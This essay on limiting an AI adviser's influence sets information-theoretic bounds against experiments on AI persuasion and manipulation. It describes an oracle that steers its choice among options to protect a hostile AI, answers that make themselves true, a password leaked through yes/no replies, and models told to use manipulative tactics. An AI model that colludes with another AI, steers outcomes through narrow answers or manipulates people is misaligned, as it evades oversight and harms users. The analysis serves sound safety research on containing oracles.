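The number of bits is a poor guide to how safe a list is. A choice among four projects takes only two bits, but it would be unsafe if one of the projects were to build a weapon. *Contest*, a 2019 post that offered prizes for good questions to ask an oracle, gives the example of choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The funder would pay for the team the oracle names and for another chosen at random, and would reward the oracle if its team had done better after a year. The post calls the list "relatively small", but a choice among a million takes about 20 bits, as many as in the last row of the table. If the scheme is reasonably safe, it is because each answer names a project that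 people have already described and could look into.

Choosing from a list can do harm even when every item on it is acceptable. A comment under the post imagines asking an oracle to pick from several courses of action, one of which would stop a hostile AI system that is about to arise. If the hostile system would give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle will recommend one of the other actions. A reviewer who checked only whether each action was harmful in itself would have approved them all.

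An answer can also make itself true. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, people ask an oracle which company's shares will do best over the next week and reward it according to how its choice ranks. With only two companies and no prediction, the first would rise by 5 per cent and the second by 2 per cent. If the oracle names the second, investors rush to buy its shares, which rise by 10 per cent. Naming either company would therefore earn the full reward, so the oracle can decide with one bit which company attracts the investors' money. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions where giving the answer doesn't change which answer is best. Checking whether a question qualifies requires predicting how investors will react.

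A check also covers only the effects that somebody looks for. Armstrong and O'Rourke look for answers that would lead people to release the system, and neither "stop" nor "continue" is likely to do that. A doctor reviewing the same two answers for a man with a sore knee would ask which drugs he takes. She might accept either answer if he were otherwise healthy, but she would rule out "continue" if he were on a blood thinner.

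## How much a few bits can change an outcome

A doctor who rules out "continue" for a patient on a blood thinner is considering what would happen to the patient, not how many answers are possible. An answer chosen from N options can carry at most log₂ N bits, but that limit doesn't determine how much better or worse off the answer will make anyone.

### What a perfect tip is worth

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, made a similar complaint in his 1966 article "Information Value Theory", which appears in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of Shannon information. Howard thought that attempts to apply Shannon's theory outside communications had mostly "come to grief". He wasn't surprised,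 because a theory based only on the probabilities of outcomes leaves out their consequences.

He measured the importance of an uncertainty by imagining a clairvoyant who will remove it for a fee. The most a decision-maker should pay is the difference between what she can expect with the clairvoyant's help and what she can expect without it. If X is the uncertain fact, m a signal about it and u(a, X) the payoff from action a, then the value of information is

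V = Σₘ p(m) maxₐ E[u(a, X) | m] − maxₐ E[u(a, X)]

where E stands for an average. To calculate the first term, she works out the best action for each signal she might get, then averages the payoffs using the probability of each signal. The second term is the payoff from the best single action she could take without a signal. Howard's clairvoyant reveals X itself, but he noted that one can also treat imperfect sources, including those that suffer from "incompetence or mendacity".

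Suppose someone will win a prize of s dollars if she correctly guesses the toss of a fair coin. Her expected winnings are s/2 without help and s with a perfect tip, so the tip is worth s/2. The tip always carries one bit, but it is worth $5 when the prize is $10 and $5 million when the prize is $10 million.

In Howard's example, a company is bidding for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what the lowest rival bid will be. The cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. If the unit is a million dollars, the company's best bid is $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000. Knowing its own cost in advance would raise the expected profit by only about $10,000. Knowing the lowest rival bid would raise it by about $281,000, which is 27 times the gain from knowing the cost.

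The difference in bits is much smaller. To the nearest $10,000, the company's cost has about 100 possible values and the rival bid about 200, so learning them takes about 6.6 and 7.6 bits. Howard attributes the difference in value to what the company can do with each fact. If it knows the rival bid, it can win the contract whenever it wants to by bidding slightly less. Knowing its own cost keeps it from bidding too little for expensive work, but doesn't help it predict whether it will win.

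Values don't add up the way bits do, either. The two facts are independent, so the information in both is the sum of the information in each. But knowing both is worth 29/96 of a million dollars, while their separate values, 1/96 and 27/96, total only 28/96. With both facts, the company never takes on work at a loss.

### The most that a signal can be worth

These figures depend on the stakes, so a limit on the value of information has to include the stakes as well as the bits. Let R be the range of payoffs, meaning the best possible payoff minus the worst. Then

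V ≤ R × √(I/2)

where I is the mutual information between the signal and the uncertain fact, in nats. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let aₘ be the action that the decision-maker takes after signal m. She could have taken aₘ without any signal, and her best uninformed action does at least as well as that. V is therefore no more than the average, over all signals, of E[u(aₘ, X) | m] − E[u(aₘ, X)].
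2. Both terms in that difference involve the same action, so they differ only because the signal changes the probabilities of X. If it moves a total probability of δ from some possibilities to others, the expected payoff changes by at most δR.
3. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that δ is at most √(D/2). Here D is the relative entropy, in nats, between the new probabilities and the old ones, the same formula that Weinberger uses for pragmatic information.
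4. The average of D over all signals is I. The average of several square roots is never more than the square root of their average, so V is at most R × √(I/2).

For the coin, R is the prize s and I is 0.693 nats, so the limit is 0.59s. The true value of a perfect tip is 0.5s. The limit comes closer to the true value when the tip is less reliable:

| How often the tip is right | Information | Gain from following it | Square-root limit |
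|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0003 bits | 0.01s | 0.01s |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.10s | 0.10s |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.40s | 0.43s |
| 100% | 1 bit | 0.50s | 0.59s |

A tip that is right 60 per cent of the time carries only 3 per cent of a bit, but it provides a fifth of the gain from a perfect tip. If the prize is $10 million, even a tip that is right 51 per cent of the time is worth $100,000. Restricting information is a weak way to restrict the gain, because the limit on the gain is proportional to the square root of the information, and halving that limit requires cutting the information to a quarter.

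Nobody can gain more than R, so the formula is useful only when I is less than two nats, or about 2.9 bits. For a short list of answers, counting the answers gives a better limit. Suppose an investor will buy if the adviser says "yes" and sell if it says "no". Without the adviser, she could toss a coin and make the same choice half the time. Measured from the worst payoff, she can expect at least half of what she would get with the advice, so the advice can add at most R/2. For N answers, the same argument gives a limit of R × (1 − 1/N), which is 90 per cent of R when there are ten answers.

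Belavkin and his co-authors describe a more general theory by Ruslan Stratonovich, who started from Shannon's rate-distortion theory. Stratonovich studied the value of information in settings from simple yes-or-no systems to processes that vary continuously in time.

These are all limits on gains. Howard's formula never gives a negative value, because his decision-maker knows how reliable the signal is and can ignore it. A user who trusts a bad adviser can end up worse off than with no advice. If a liar always names the wrong side of the coin and the user believes him, she never wins, although she would have won half the time by guessing. Each lie still carries a full bit, so if she knew he was lying, she could win every time by choosing the other side.

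She could lose even more if she would otherwise have done well. A pensioner who was going to leave her savings in the bank might hand them all to a fraudster because an adviser told her to. The square-root limit would still hold, since she has gained nothing, but it doesn't rule out her losing all of R, even if the advice carried no information.

### Kelly's gambler

The number of bits a gambler receives limits what he can gain if he keeps reinvesting his winnings. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found this while looking for a use of Shannon's transmission rate that didn't involve coding. Some engineers were already designing radar detectors to maximise the rate, although Shannon's theorem gives it a meaning only for coded messages. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), Kelly called this practice unjustified without further analysis. The alternative was to assign a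 cost to each kind of error, but he thought it "too general to shed any light" on the particular problems of communication.

Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the results are always correct, he should bet everything he has each time, and after N bets he will have 2ᴺ times his original money.

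If the wire is right only nine times in ten, betting everything still maximises his expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 1.8 per bet. After ten bets, his expected wealth is about 357 times his original stake. But he has only a 35 per cent chance of having any money left, in which case he has 1,024 times his stake. If he carries on indefinitely, he is certain to go broke.

Kelly therefore had him bet a fixed fraction f of his money each time. If the tip is right with probability q and wrong with probability p, the long-run growth rate, in doublings per bet, is

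G = q log₂(1 + f) + p log₂(1 − f)

This is highest when f = q − p. If the tip is right 90 per cent of the time, the gambler should bet 80 per cent of his money, so a win multiplies his money by 1.8 and a loss by 0.2. Nine wins and one loss would multiply it by about 40, or by about 1.44 per bet. That is 0.53 doublings per bet, and each tip carries 0.53 bits. Kelly proved that the two numbers are always equal when the odds are fair.

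The number of bits in a tip equals the number of times it lets a bettor double the stake, because fair odds tie the size of the winnings to the probability of the result. A tip that names the winner among 16 equally matched horses carries four bits, and fair odds multiply a winning stake by 16, which is four doublings. A longer shot pays more but takes more information to identify. In the coin-guessing contest, by contrast, the organiser could offer any prize he liked, whatever the probability of winning.

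Odds are often unfair, so a gambler may be able to make money without a private wire. Kelly showed that if the bookmaker takes no cut, the wire still adds the same amount to the growth rate. Barron and Cover extended the limit to stock markets in general in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information* (1988). They showed that each bit at most doubles the resulting wealth, and that some of the markets Kelly had studied reach this limit.

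An adviser may have to describe what it knows in very few bits. *The Efficiency of Investment Information* (Erkip and Cover, 1998) gives a formula for the largest increase in growth an investor can get from a description sent at a limited rate. The increase can be smaller than the number of bits sent. For example, telling Kelly's gambler which team the wire has named takes a full binary digit but adds only 0.53 doublings, because the wire is sometimes wrong.

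The limit applies to the ratio by which wealth grows, so the same doubling can add $10 or $10 million, depending on the starting wealth. The limit also depends on reinvestment. Kelly considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but doesn't let him reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. With the 90 per cent tip, he makes an average of 80 cents a week. If she let him bet $1,000, he would average $800 from the same 0.53 bits, so his gain depends on the stakes, as it does in Howard's theory.

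Barron and Cover also found a limit on how much growth an investor loses by believing the wrong probabilities. The loss is at most the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the ones he believes. Suppose the wire is broken and its tips are right only half the time, but the gambler still thinks they are right nine times in ten. He keeps betting 80 per cent of his money, so one win and one loss together multiply his wealth by 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. In the long run he loses about 40 per cent of his wealth per bet. The relative entropy is 0.74 bits, and this loss equals the limit it sets.

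If he believed the broken wire was never wrong, the relative entropy would be infinite. He would bet everything on each tip and lose it all the first time one was wrong. The tips carry no information about the games in either case, so his losses depend on how much he trusts them.

### Making a system more predictable

Information also limits how predictable a controller can make something. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, who did this work at MIT, compare controllers that observe a system before acting on it with controllers that act blindly. A hand brake is a blind controller, because it works in the same way whatever the car is doing. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, first stated the following limit, and they developed it further in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004):

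reduction in entropy ≤ the most that blind control can achieve + I(X; C)

Here X is the state of the system at the start and C is the controller's action.

Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip the switch or leave it alone. A blind controller can't make the lamp's final state any more certain. A controller that looks first can make sure the lamp ends up off, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, the controller gets 0.53 bits of information, and the lamp ends up off nine times in ten. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the 0.53 bits of information removed 0.53 bits of entropy.

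A guessing game shows why blind control needs its own term. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 possible strings of five binary digits, all equally likely, and a player enters a guess. If the guess is right, the computer prints 00000. Otherwise it prints the string it picked. The picked string has five bits of entropy, and the player wants the printed string to have as little as possible.

If she can't see any of the computer's string, her best move is to enter any string except 00000. If she enters 11111, for instance, the computer prints 00000 whenever it picks 00000 or 11111, which lowers the entropy to 4.94 bits. If she can see the first digit of the computer's string, she can lower the entropy to 4.85 bits, and with two digits to 4.64. If she can see all five, she can always match the string, so the computer always prints 00000 and the entropy is zero.

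Seeing the string doesn't help unless she uses it well. If she sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each, she never matches and the entropy stays at five bits. Her entry depends completely on the computer's string, but she does worse than a good player who can't see the string.

The blind player removed only about 0.06 bits, but Touchette and Lloyd's blind term is larger because it is the most that a fixed action could remove from any starting distribution, not just the one in the game. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, entering 11111 would make the result certain and remove a whole bit. The blind term in this game is therefore one bit, and a player who sees two digits can remove at most three bits, though she actually removes only about 0.36.

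The blind term has to cover other starting distributions because a controller that has observed the system acts on a narrower distribution. For example, suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of four trays, and a player can pull only one of two levers. One lever tips trays 1 and 2 into a box, and the other tips trays 3 and 4 into it. Pulling either lever blindly reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. If the player learns which pair holds the marble, which takes one bit, she can always tip it into the box, reducing the entropy to zero.

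That one bit therefore let her remove 1.5 bits more than she could have removed blindly from the same position. This is still within the limit. If the marble were equally likely to be in tray 1, tray 2 or the box, the first lever alone would remove log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the limit for a player with one bit of information is at least 2.58 bits. Touchette and Lloyd point out in the 2004 paper that one can't calculate the blind term from the actual starting distribution alone.

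Blind control can remove a lot of entropy when one action brings many states to the same result. A master switch can turn off 1,000 lamps without anyone checking which are on. If each lamp was equally likely to be on or off, that removes 1,000 bits. Touchette and Lloyd proved that no random mixture of blind actions removes more entropy than the best single one.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy. If every patient on a blood thinner took ibuprofen each night, their behavior would be perfectly predictable, but the combination would cause some to bleed.

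### A password that opens a million-bit channel

Learning 50 bits can give somebody more than 50 extra bits of control over an outcome, as the example of a lock shows.

Suppose a channel can carry a million-bit message, but only if the sender also enters a randomly chosen 50-bit password. If the password is wrong, the receiver gets a zero whatever the message was. A sender who doesn't know the password will guess it about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so the channel's capacity for her is about a billionth of a bit per attempt. Once she knows it, the capacity is about a million bits.

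Almost all of that increase comes from the last few bits of the password. A sender who knows 49 of the 50 bits will guess the last one correctly half the time, which gives her a capacity of about 500,000 bits, and learning the last bit doubles that capacity.

"Control" here means how much choice the sender has over the outcome. We can measure it by giving her a random goal and calculating the mutual information between that goal and what the receiver gets. Touchette and Lloyd instead measure how much more certain the outcome becomes. Without the password, the receiver gets a zero nearly every time, so the outcome already has almost no entropy. Knowing the password lets the sender choose between far more outcomes, but it can hardly reduce the entropy further.

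Their limit also holds if we change the example so that the password does help remove entropy. Suppose it protects a computer memory containing a million random bits. Someone who knows the password can set them all to zero, removing a million bits of entropy, while someone who doesn't can do almost nothing. But the blind term covers every starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same. In that case, a controller that always entered that password could erase the memory without observing anything. The blind term is therefore at least a million bits, so the limit is too high to restrict what someone who has learned the password can do.

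An AI adviser that knew the password could pass it on in 50 yes-or-no answers. The user could then send any message of up to a million bits. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the user chooses the message and the adviser supplies only the password. The four-digit code to a hospital drug cabinet contains about 13 bits, but anyone who learns it can take the drugs inside.

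### An adviser that always says "sell"

Answers with zero entropy can still change what people do. Suppose an AI adviser answers "sell" to everybody who asks about their shares. By Howard's formula for the value of information, its answers are worth nothing. An investor who understood this would ignore them, but others might sell.

But if 1,000 people ask and 700 of them sell, when only 100 would have sold had the adviser said nothing, its answers have added 600 sellers. If each sells $10,000 in shares, that is an extra $6 million of sales. Prices might fall as a result, which would also affect people who never used the adviser.

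Mutual information doesn't capture these extra sales, because the adviser says "sell" regardless of what it knows or wants. Counting works better here if silence is treated as a second output, because the two outputs can lead to results as different as nobody selling and everybody selling.

Someone who asks only once cannot tell that the adviser always gives the same answer. She sees the word "sell", just as she would if the adviser had studied the company carefully. To find out, she would have to ask about other shares or compare answers with other people.

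The limits in the table apply to different quantities, and each depends on something besides the number of bits:

| Result | What it limits | What else the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the answers | The number of patterns of conduct an adviser can choose between | Which outputs the recipient can tell apart |
| Square-root bound | The expected gain from acting on a signal | The range of payoffs |
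| Growth of wealth | The increase in an investor's long-run growth rate | Whether he can reinvest his winnings |
| Control of a system | The reduction in the entropy of the system's state | What blind control could achieve from any starting distribution |

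## What experiments show about AI advice and conduct

The figure of 600 extra sellers depended on knowing how many investors would have sold if the adviser had said nothing. We can state that number in an invented example, but we have to estimate it for real investors.

### Letting chance decide who gets the answer

The usual solution is to choose at random who gets the answer. Suppose a clinic has 200 patients on a blood thinner who also take ibuprofen. It picks 100 at random and has an AI adviser tell them to stop taking ibuprofen, while the other 100 get only the pharmacy's leaflet. If 80 patients stop in the first group and 70 in the second, the adviser's estimated average influence, compared with the leaflet, is 10 percentage points.

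Because only the draw decided who was in which group, the groups should be similar in everything else, including how much people's knees hurt. The clinic couldn't assume this if it compared patients who chose to consult an AI adviser with patients who didn't. Those who consulted one may already have been worried about ibuprofen, and many of them might have stopped taking it anyway.

Random assignment can still put more of the obedient patients in one group by luck. For groups of 100, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 12 points. The true influence could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 22 points. Because that range includes zero, the difference is not statistically significant, even though ten more patients stopped. With 1,000 patients in each group, the margin would be less than 4 points.

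Dropout can also bias the results. If patients who ignored the adviser are too embarrassed to take the clinic's follow-up call, they will be missing from the data, and the advice will look more effective than it was.

An experiment measures Weaver's effectiveness level directly only if it measures what people do. The clinic could ask patients whether they think ibuprofen is risky, whether they mean to stop taking it, or whether they have stopped, or it could count their tablets. Each measure is closer to conduct than the one before, and usually harder to collect. Most experiments on AI persuasion have measured opinions.

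### Opinions about politics

The largest set of experiments is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The team recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 large language models on 707 political issues. Several of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Researchers from the institute also worked on three later studies of influence.

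Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some other strategies, such as recasting the argument in moral terms, did worse than the basic instruction to persuade. Giving a model personal details about the participant added less than half a point, so the fear of arguments tailored to each voter seems exaggerated for these models.

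Special training mattered more. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and had a small open-source model send that reply each time. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

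None of this shows whether a person could have done as well. To test that, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, randomly assigned people to discuss a British policy with an AI system or a human persuader, or to have a neutral chat with an AI system. Participants didn't know whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions, who researched the issues in advance and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For a second experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI system that had out-persuaded them and studied what it would have said in their place.

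| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, but by only 4 or 5 points more than a good debater did. As with the clinic's texts and phone calls, which figure applies depends on what the AI system would replace.

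### Length and information

If long messages persuade because they are long, limiting their length should limit their influence. The experiment with coached debaters also tested an AI system restricted to writing about as much as a debater, and about as quickly. The unrestricted systems replied almost at once and wrote 294 words at a time. The restricted version wrote about 55 words and took about 92 seconds, and it no longer had a lead over the coached debaters.

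The handicapped version was still persuasive. Conversations with both versions lasted about six and a half turns, so the handicap cut the AI system's output by more than 80 per cent, from roughly 1,900 words per conversation to 350. The effect on opinion fell by 30 per cent, or 4.2 points out of about 14. The 2025 experiments had similar results. Some participants only read a 200-word message, and conversations with the same models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive, so the message had about two-thirds of the effect of a whole conversation.

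The number of factual claims seems to predict persuasion better than the number of words. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims that could be fact-checked and found that each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The correlation across persuasion strategies was 0.76, but this estimate was very uncertain (0.05 to 0.99). In the experiments with expert persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. When Hackenburg and colleagues included both claims and words in a statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. The handicap reduced the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

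These results don't prove that claims cause persuasion, because nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. The handicap changed length and speed together, and a person who has 92 seconds between messages has more time to think of objections, which could account for part of the drop.

"Information" here also has a different meaning from the one in Shannon's theory. It is measured by counting claims, whether true or false. Counting only the accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (75 per cent of the variation instead of 89). The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether participants felt their partner had made things up. A model may therefore change someone's mind about immigration with invented statistics.

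### Signatures and donations

The best evidence on whether opinions and actions change together comes from two experiments that measured both in the same people. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) assigned 14,779 British adults to talk with an AI system that either argued for a real petition or chatted about something neutral, such as recycling. Participants rated their support for the petition before and after the conversation. They could then sign it on a separate website by giving their name and email address and agreeing to get updates. The researchers counted only people who completed every step as having signed.

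In the first experiment, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which used newer models and different strategies, the increase was 19.7 points. The effects were smaller for acts that took more money or effort. In the first experiment, participants gave the campaigning organisation an extra 4.9 per cent of a small bonus. They also clicked a button to raise money for it 2.3 more times, out of a possible 100, but the increase in clicks depended on a single petition about child poverty.

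The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for increasing support for a petition but the worst for getting people to sign it. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the others. Across the conditions of the first experiment, participants' reports of how much they had learned correlated at 0.87 with changes in support and at −0.15 with changes in signing.

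The effects on support and on signing had a correlation of 0.05 across the 15 conditions of that experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that research on opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. That seems right as a warning about ranking strategies, but the test was weak. With only eight strategies, even a correlation of 0.7 would have fallen short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. All eight also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

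What people believe can still affect what they do. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who already had. Someone who has always thought that pigs deserve better may not need new facts about pigs, only to be asked to sign. His opinion hardly changes, so an experiment that measured only opinion would record almost no influence.

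The final test in the experiments with expert persuaders involved real money. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. A control group had the same choice after a conversation about something neutral. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI system, which explained what individual donations achieve, increased it by 21.3 pence.

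That is more than three times as much, but the canvassers had to type their appeals to strangers, and some are probably more persuasive on a doorstep. The control group was also small, at 341 people, so the canvassers' true effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The direct comparison between the AI system and the canvassers is more precise, with a difference of 14.7 pence and a margin of about 3.4.

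### A developer's test for manipulation

AI developers have begun to run experiments of this kind on their own models. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model tried to push each participant towards one side of a policy question, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious, which participants learned only afterwards.

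The comparison group turned over cards that also favoured one side, which made the baseline more demanding than a neutral chat. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a conversation with the model beyond that of one-sided cards.

| Subject | Opinions | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more than with cards | More people signed a petition | No significant difference in donations |
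| Investment | Changed more than with cards | No significant difference in requests for a financial adviser | More people invested a bonus |
| Supplements | Mixed | No significant difference in requests for a health adviser | No significant difference in paying for a trial |

The results for supplements show how much depends on the baseline. The cards on supplements were presented as focus group reviews and were unusually persuasive. One version of the model strengthened people's existing views less than the cards did. It may still have had considerable influence compared with saying nothing, but this experiment can't show that.

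The researchers also compared two sets of instructions. Both gave the model the same hidden goal, but one told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false promises, and the other instead told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies under the first set contained at least one such tactic, compared with 8.8 per cent under the second. Yet the two sets were equally effective on most measures. Appeals to fear and guilt, which were among the most common tactics, were associated with less change in belief and behaviour.

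So the number of manipulative phrases poorly predicted what people did, at least for this model. Akbulut and colleagues recommend measuring both the phrases and people's behavior, because they consider an attempt to bypass somebody's reasoning harmful even if it fails.

### Advice that people took home

The models in all these experiments were trying to persuade people. Most people who consult an AI adviser want help with their own problem, and the adviser has no side to argue for. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They had a representative British sample of 2,302 people talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

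Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. The control figure is high for people who had only chatted about hobbies, but the model gave them suggestions too, about two for every five exchanges.

The 16-point difference is hard to interpret because it compares how often people followed advice on two subjects, not how much the advice changed what they did. If the model told a man with a bad back to walk every evening and he did, he might have been about to start anyway. To find out, the researchers would have needed to ask about walking both in the group that got advice and in a group with similar problems that got none. They also relied on participants' own reports, and some people may have said they followed the advice to be polite.

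One comparison in the trial has a clear baseline, because the researchers chose at random which conversations would use the participant's personal details. People whose adviser had those details followed the advice 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 73.6 per cent for the rest. That gain of 4.1 points is small, but larger than the half a point that personal details added in the political experiments. The two figures measure different things, and it makes sense that an adviser who knows about someone's bad knee will suggest something they can do.

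Participants were no less likely to follow advice when more was at stake. More than 60 per cent followed it even when its consequences were serious or hard to reverse, as judged by another AI model that read the transcripts. Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to the reasons given for advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when it was badly justified.

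Message length made no detectable difference here to whether people followed the advice. Conversations with more suggestions relative to their length were slightly more likely to lead to action, though more suggestions also give a person more chances to follow one.

The advice did not measurably improve people's well-being. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group immediately afterwards, and no different by the follow-up. Howard's standard values a signal by the improvement it brings, so the advice had no value on this measure, even though most people said they had acted on it. But well-being is a blunt measure, since someone who took good advice about a pension wouldn't feel any happier three weeks later.

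The trial provides little evidence about bad advice, because Luettgau and colleagues filtered out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. They estimate that these replies made up 0.09 per cent of the model's messages.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, describes about 50 cases in which people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that an AI system had drafted or coached them to write. Many told the system they had sent the message, and they often regretted it immediately. One complained that "it wasn't me". Some messages led to arguments or to the recipient blocking the sender.

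These cases are much closer to conduct than a rating on a scale, since people sent the texts and lost relationships. But they have no baseline. A man who asks for help with an angry message to his ex-wife might have written a worse one himself. The cases also came to light because people returned to complain, and those who were pleased had less reason to mention it. So 50 cases can show that such harm happens, but not how often, or how much of it people would have caused themselves without help.

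### Novices in a laboratory

Deciding to follow advice doesn't help a person who can't carry it out. In Ackoff's terms, an answer can change which action someone chooses without changing that action's efficiency, which is its chance of producing the outcome.

This matters for safety in biology. Language models have outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, and some researchers worry that the models could help an untrained person do dangerous work. A written test can't show whether a novice would ask the right questions, understand the answers and have steady enough hands. Earlier trials with real laboratory work were rare, and many had ten participants or fewer.

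Hong and colleagues report a much larger experiment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with or without help from language models. Independent judges assessed the results, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. The novices with ample AI help did not do significantly better on the main measure.

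This result is about outcomes, and the novices may well have done many things differently because of what the models told them. As with the clinic's 200 patients, "not significant" doesn't mean there was no effect, because a trial of this size could miss a modest one. The models also date from mid-2025. Developers have since released much more capable ones, and a model better at spotting a beginner's mistakes might lead to a different result.

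### Time, stakes and other people

Few researchers have followed up to see what people do later. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. The team that tested expert persuaders contacted its participants again after five to ten months. In the conversations they could follow up, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked about Save the Children received a new bonus after four and a half months, and neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

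The effects of an act can last longer than the opinion that prompted it. A donor who loses interest in a charity doesn't get her pound back, and a man who texts his ex-wife can't take back what he said. The decay in persuasion is therefore reassuring about a single conversation that changes someone's views, but much less reassuring about one that leads him to do something irreversible the same evening.

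The effects of asking for advice every day, as many people now do, are also unclear. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI system on five consecutive days. Some systems remembered earlier conversations or had details from a questionnaire, while others had neither. The researchers attribute changes in how useful and close the system seemed to participants mainly to repeated exposure. But every participant talked to an AI system each day, so there was no comparison group to show how attitudes would have changed without one.

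Longer trials exist, but few measure conduct. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial with nearly 1,000 people, but it measured how they felt. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which participants logged their food every day. Such logs are about as close to conduct as an experiment can get without observing people directly, and the researchers needed daily reminders and weekly vouchers to keep participants logging.

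The stakes in all the persuasion experiments were low. Researchers can't ethically test whether an AI system could talk a pensioner out of her savings, so they use a £1 bonus instead. The results may not apply to large sums. People might think harder when more money is involved, or they might rely more on an adviser because the decision frightens them.

Most participants were volunteers who were paid for their attention. Outside a study, the hard part may be getting people to argue with an AI system for ten minutes. Results also don't carry over reliably from one country to another. In Google DeepMind's experiments, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries showed a significant difference.

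Random assignment of individuals also assumes that the answer one person gets doesn't affect anyone else in the experiment. Suppose the adviser tells a patient to stop taking ibuprofen, and the patient warns his brother, who is in the comparison group. If the brother stops too, the advice has influenced two people, but the measured difference between the groups gets smaller. To count both, the clinic would have to randomly assign whole families or towns, which none of these experiments did. They also couldn't have detected a fall in share prices caused by thousands of people selling at once.

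The experiments also did not restrict any AI system to a short list of answers. The tightest limit was the debater's pace of 55 words per reply. By Shannon's estimate for English, 55 words contain roughly 700 bits, while a choice between "stop" and "continue" contains at most one. A simple experiment could test such a restriction by giving one group of patients only the word "stop", a second group "stop" with a full explanation, and a third only the leaflet, and then counting the tablets.

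## Whether an AI adviser should be bounded at the effectiveness level

Counting tablets takes more work than counting permitted answers, so an engineer who wants to limit an AI adviser needs a reason to bother with conduct at all. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. An AI adviser affects the world only through what recipients do with its answers.
2. Any steering must therefore pass through changed conduct.
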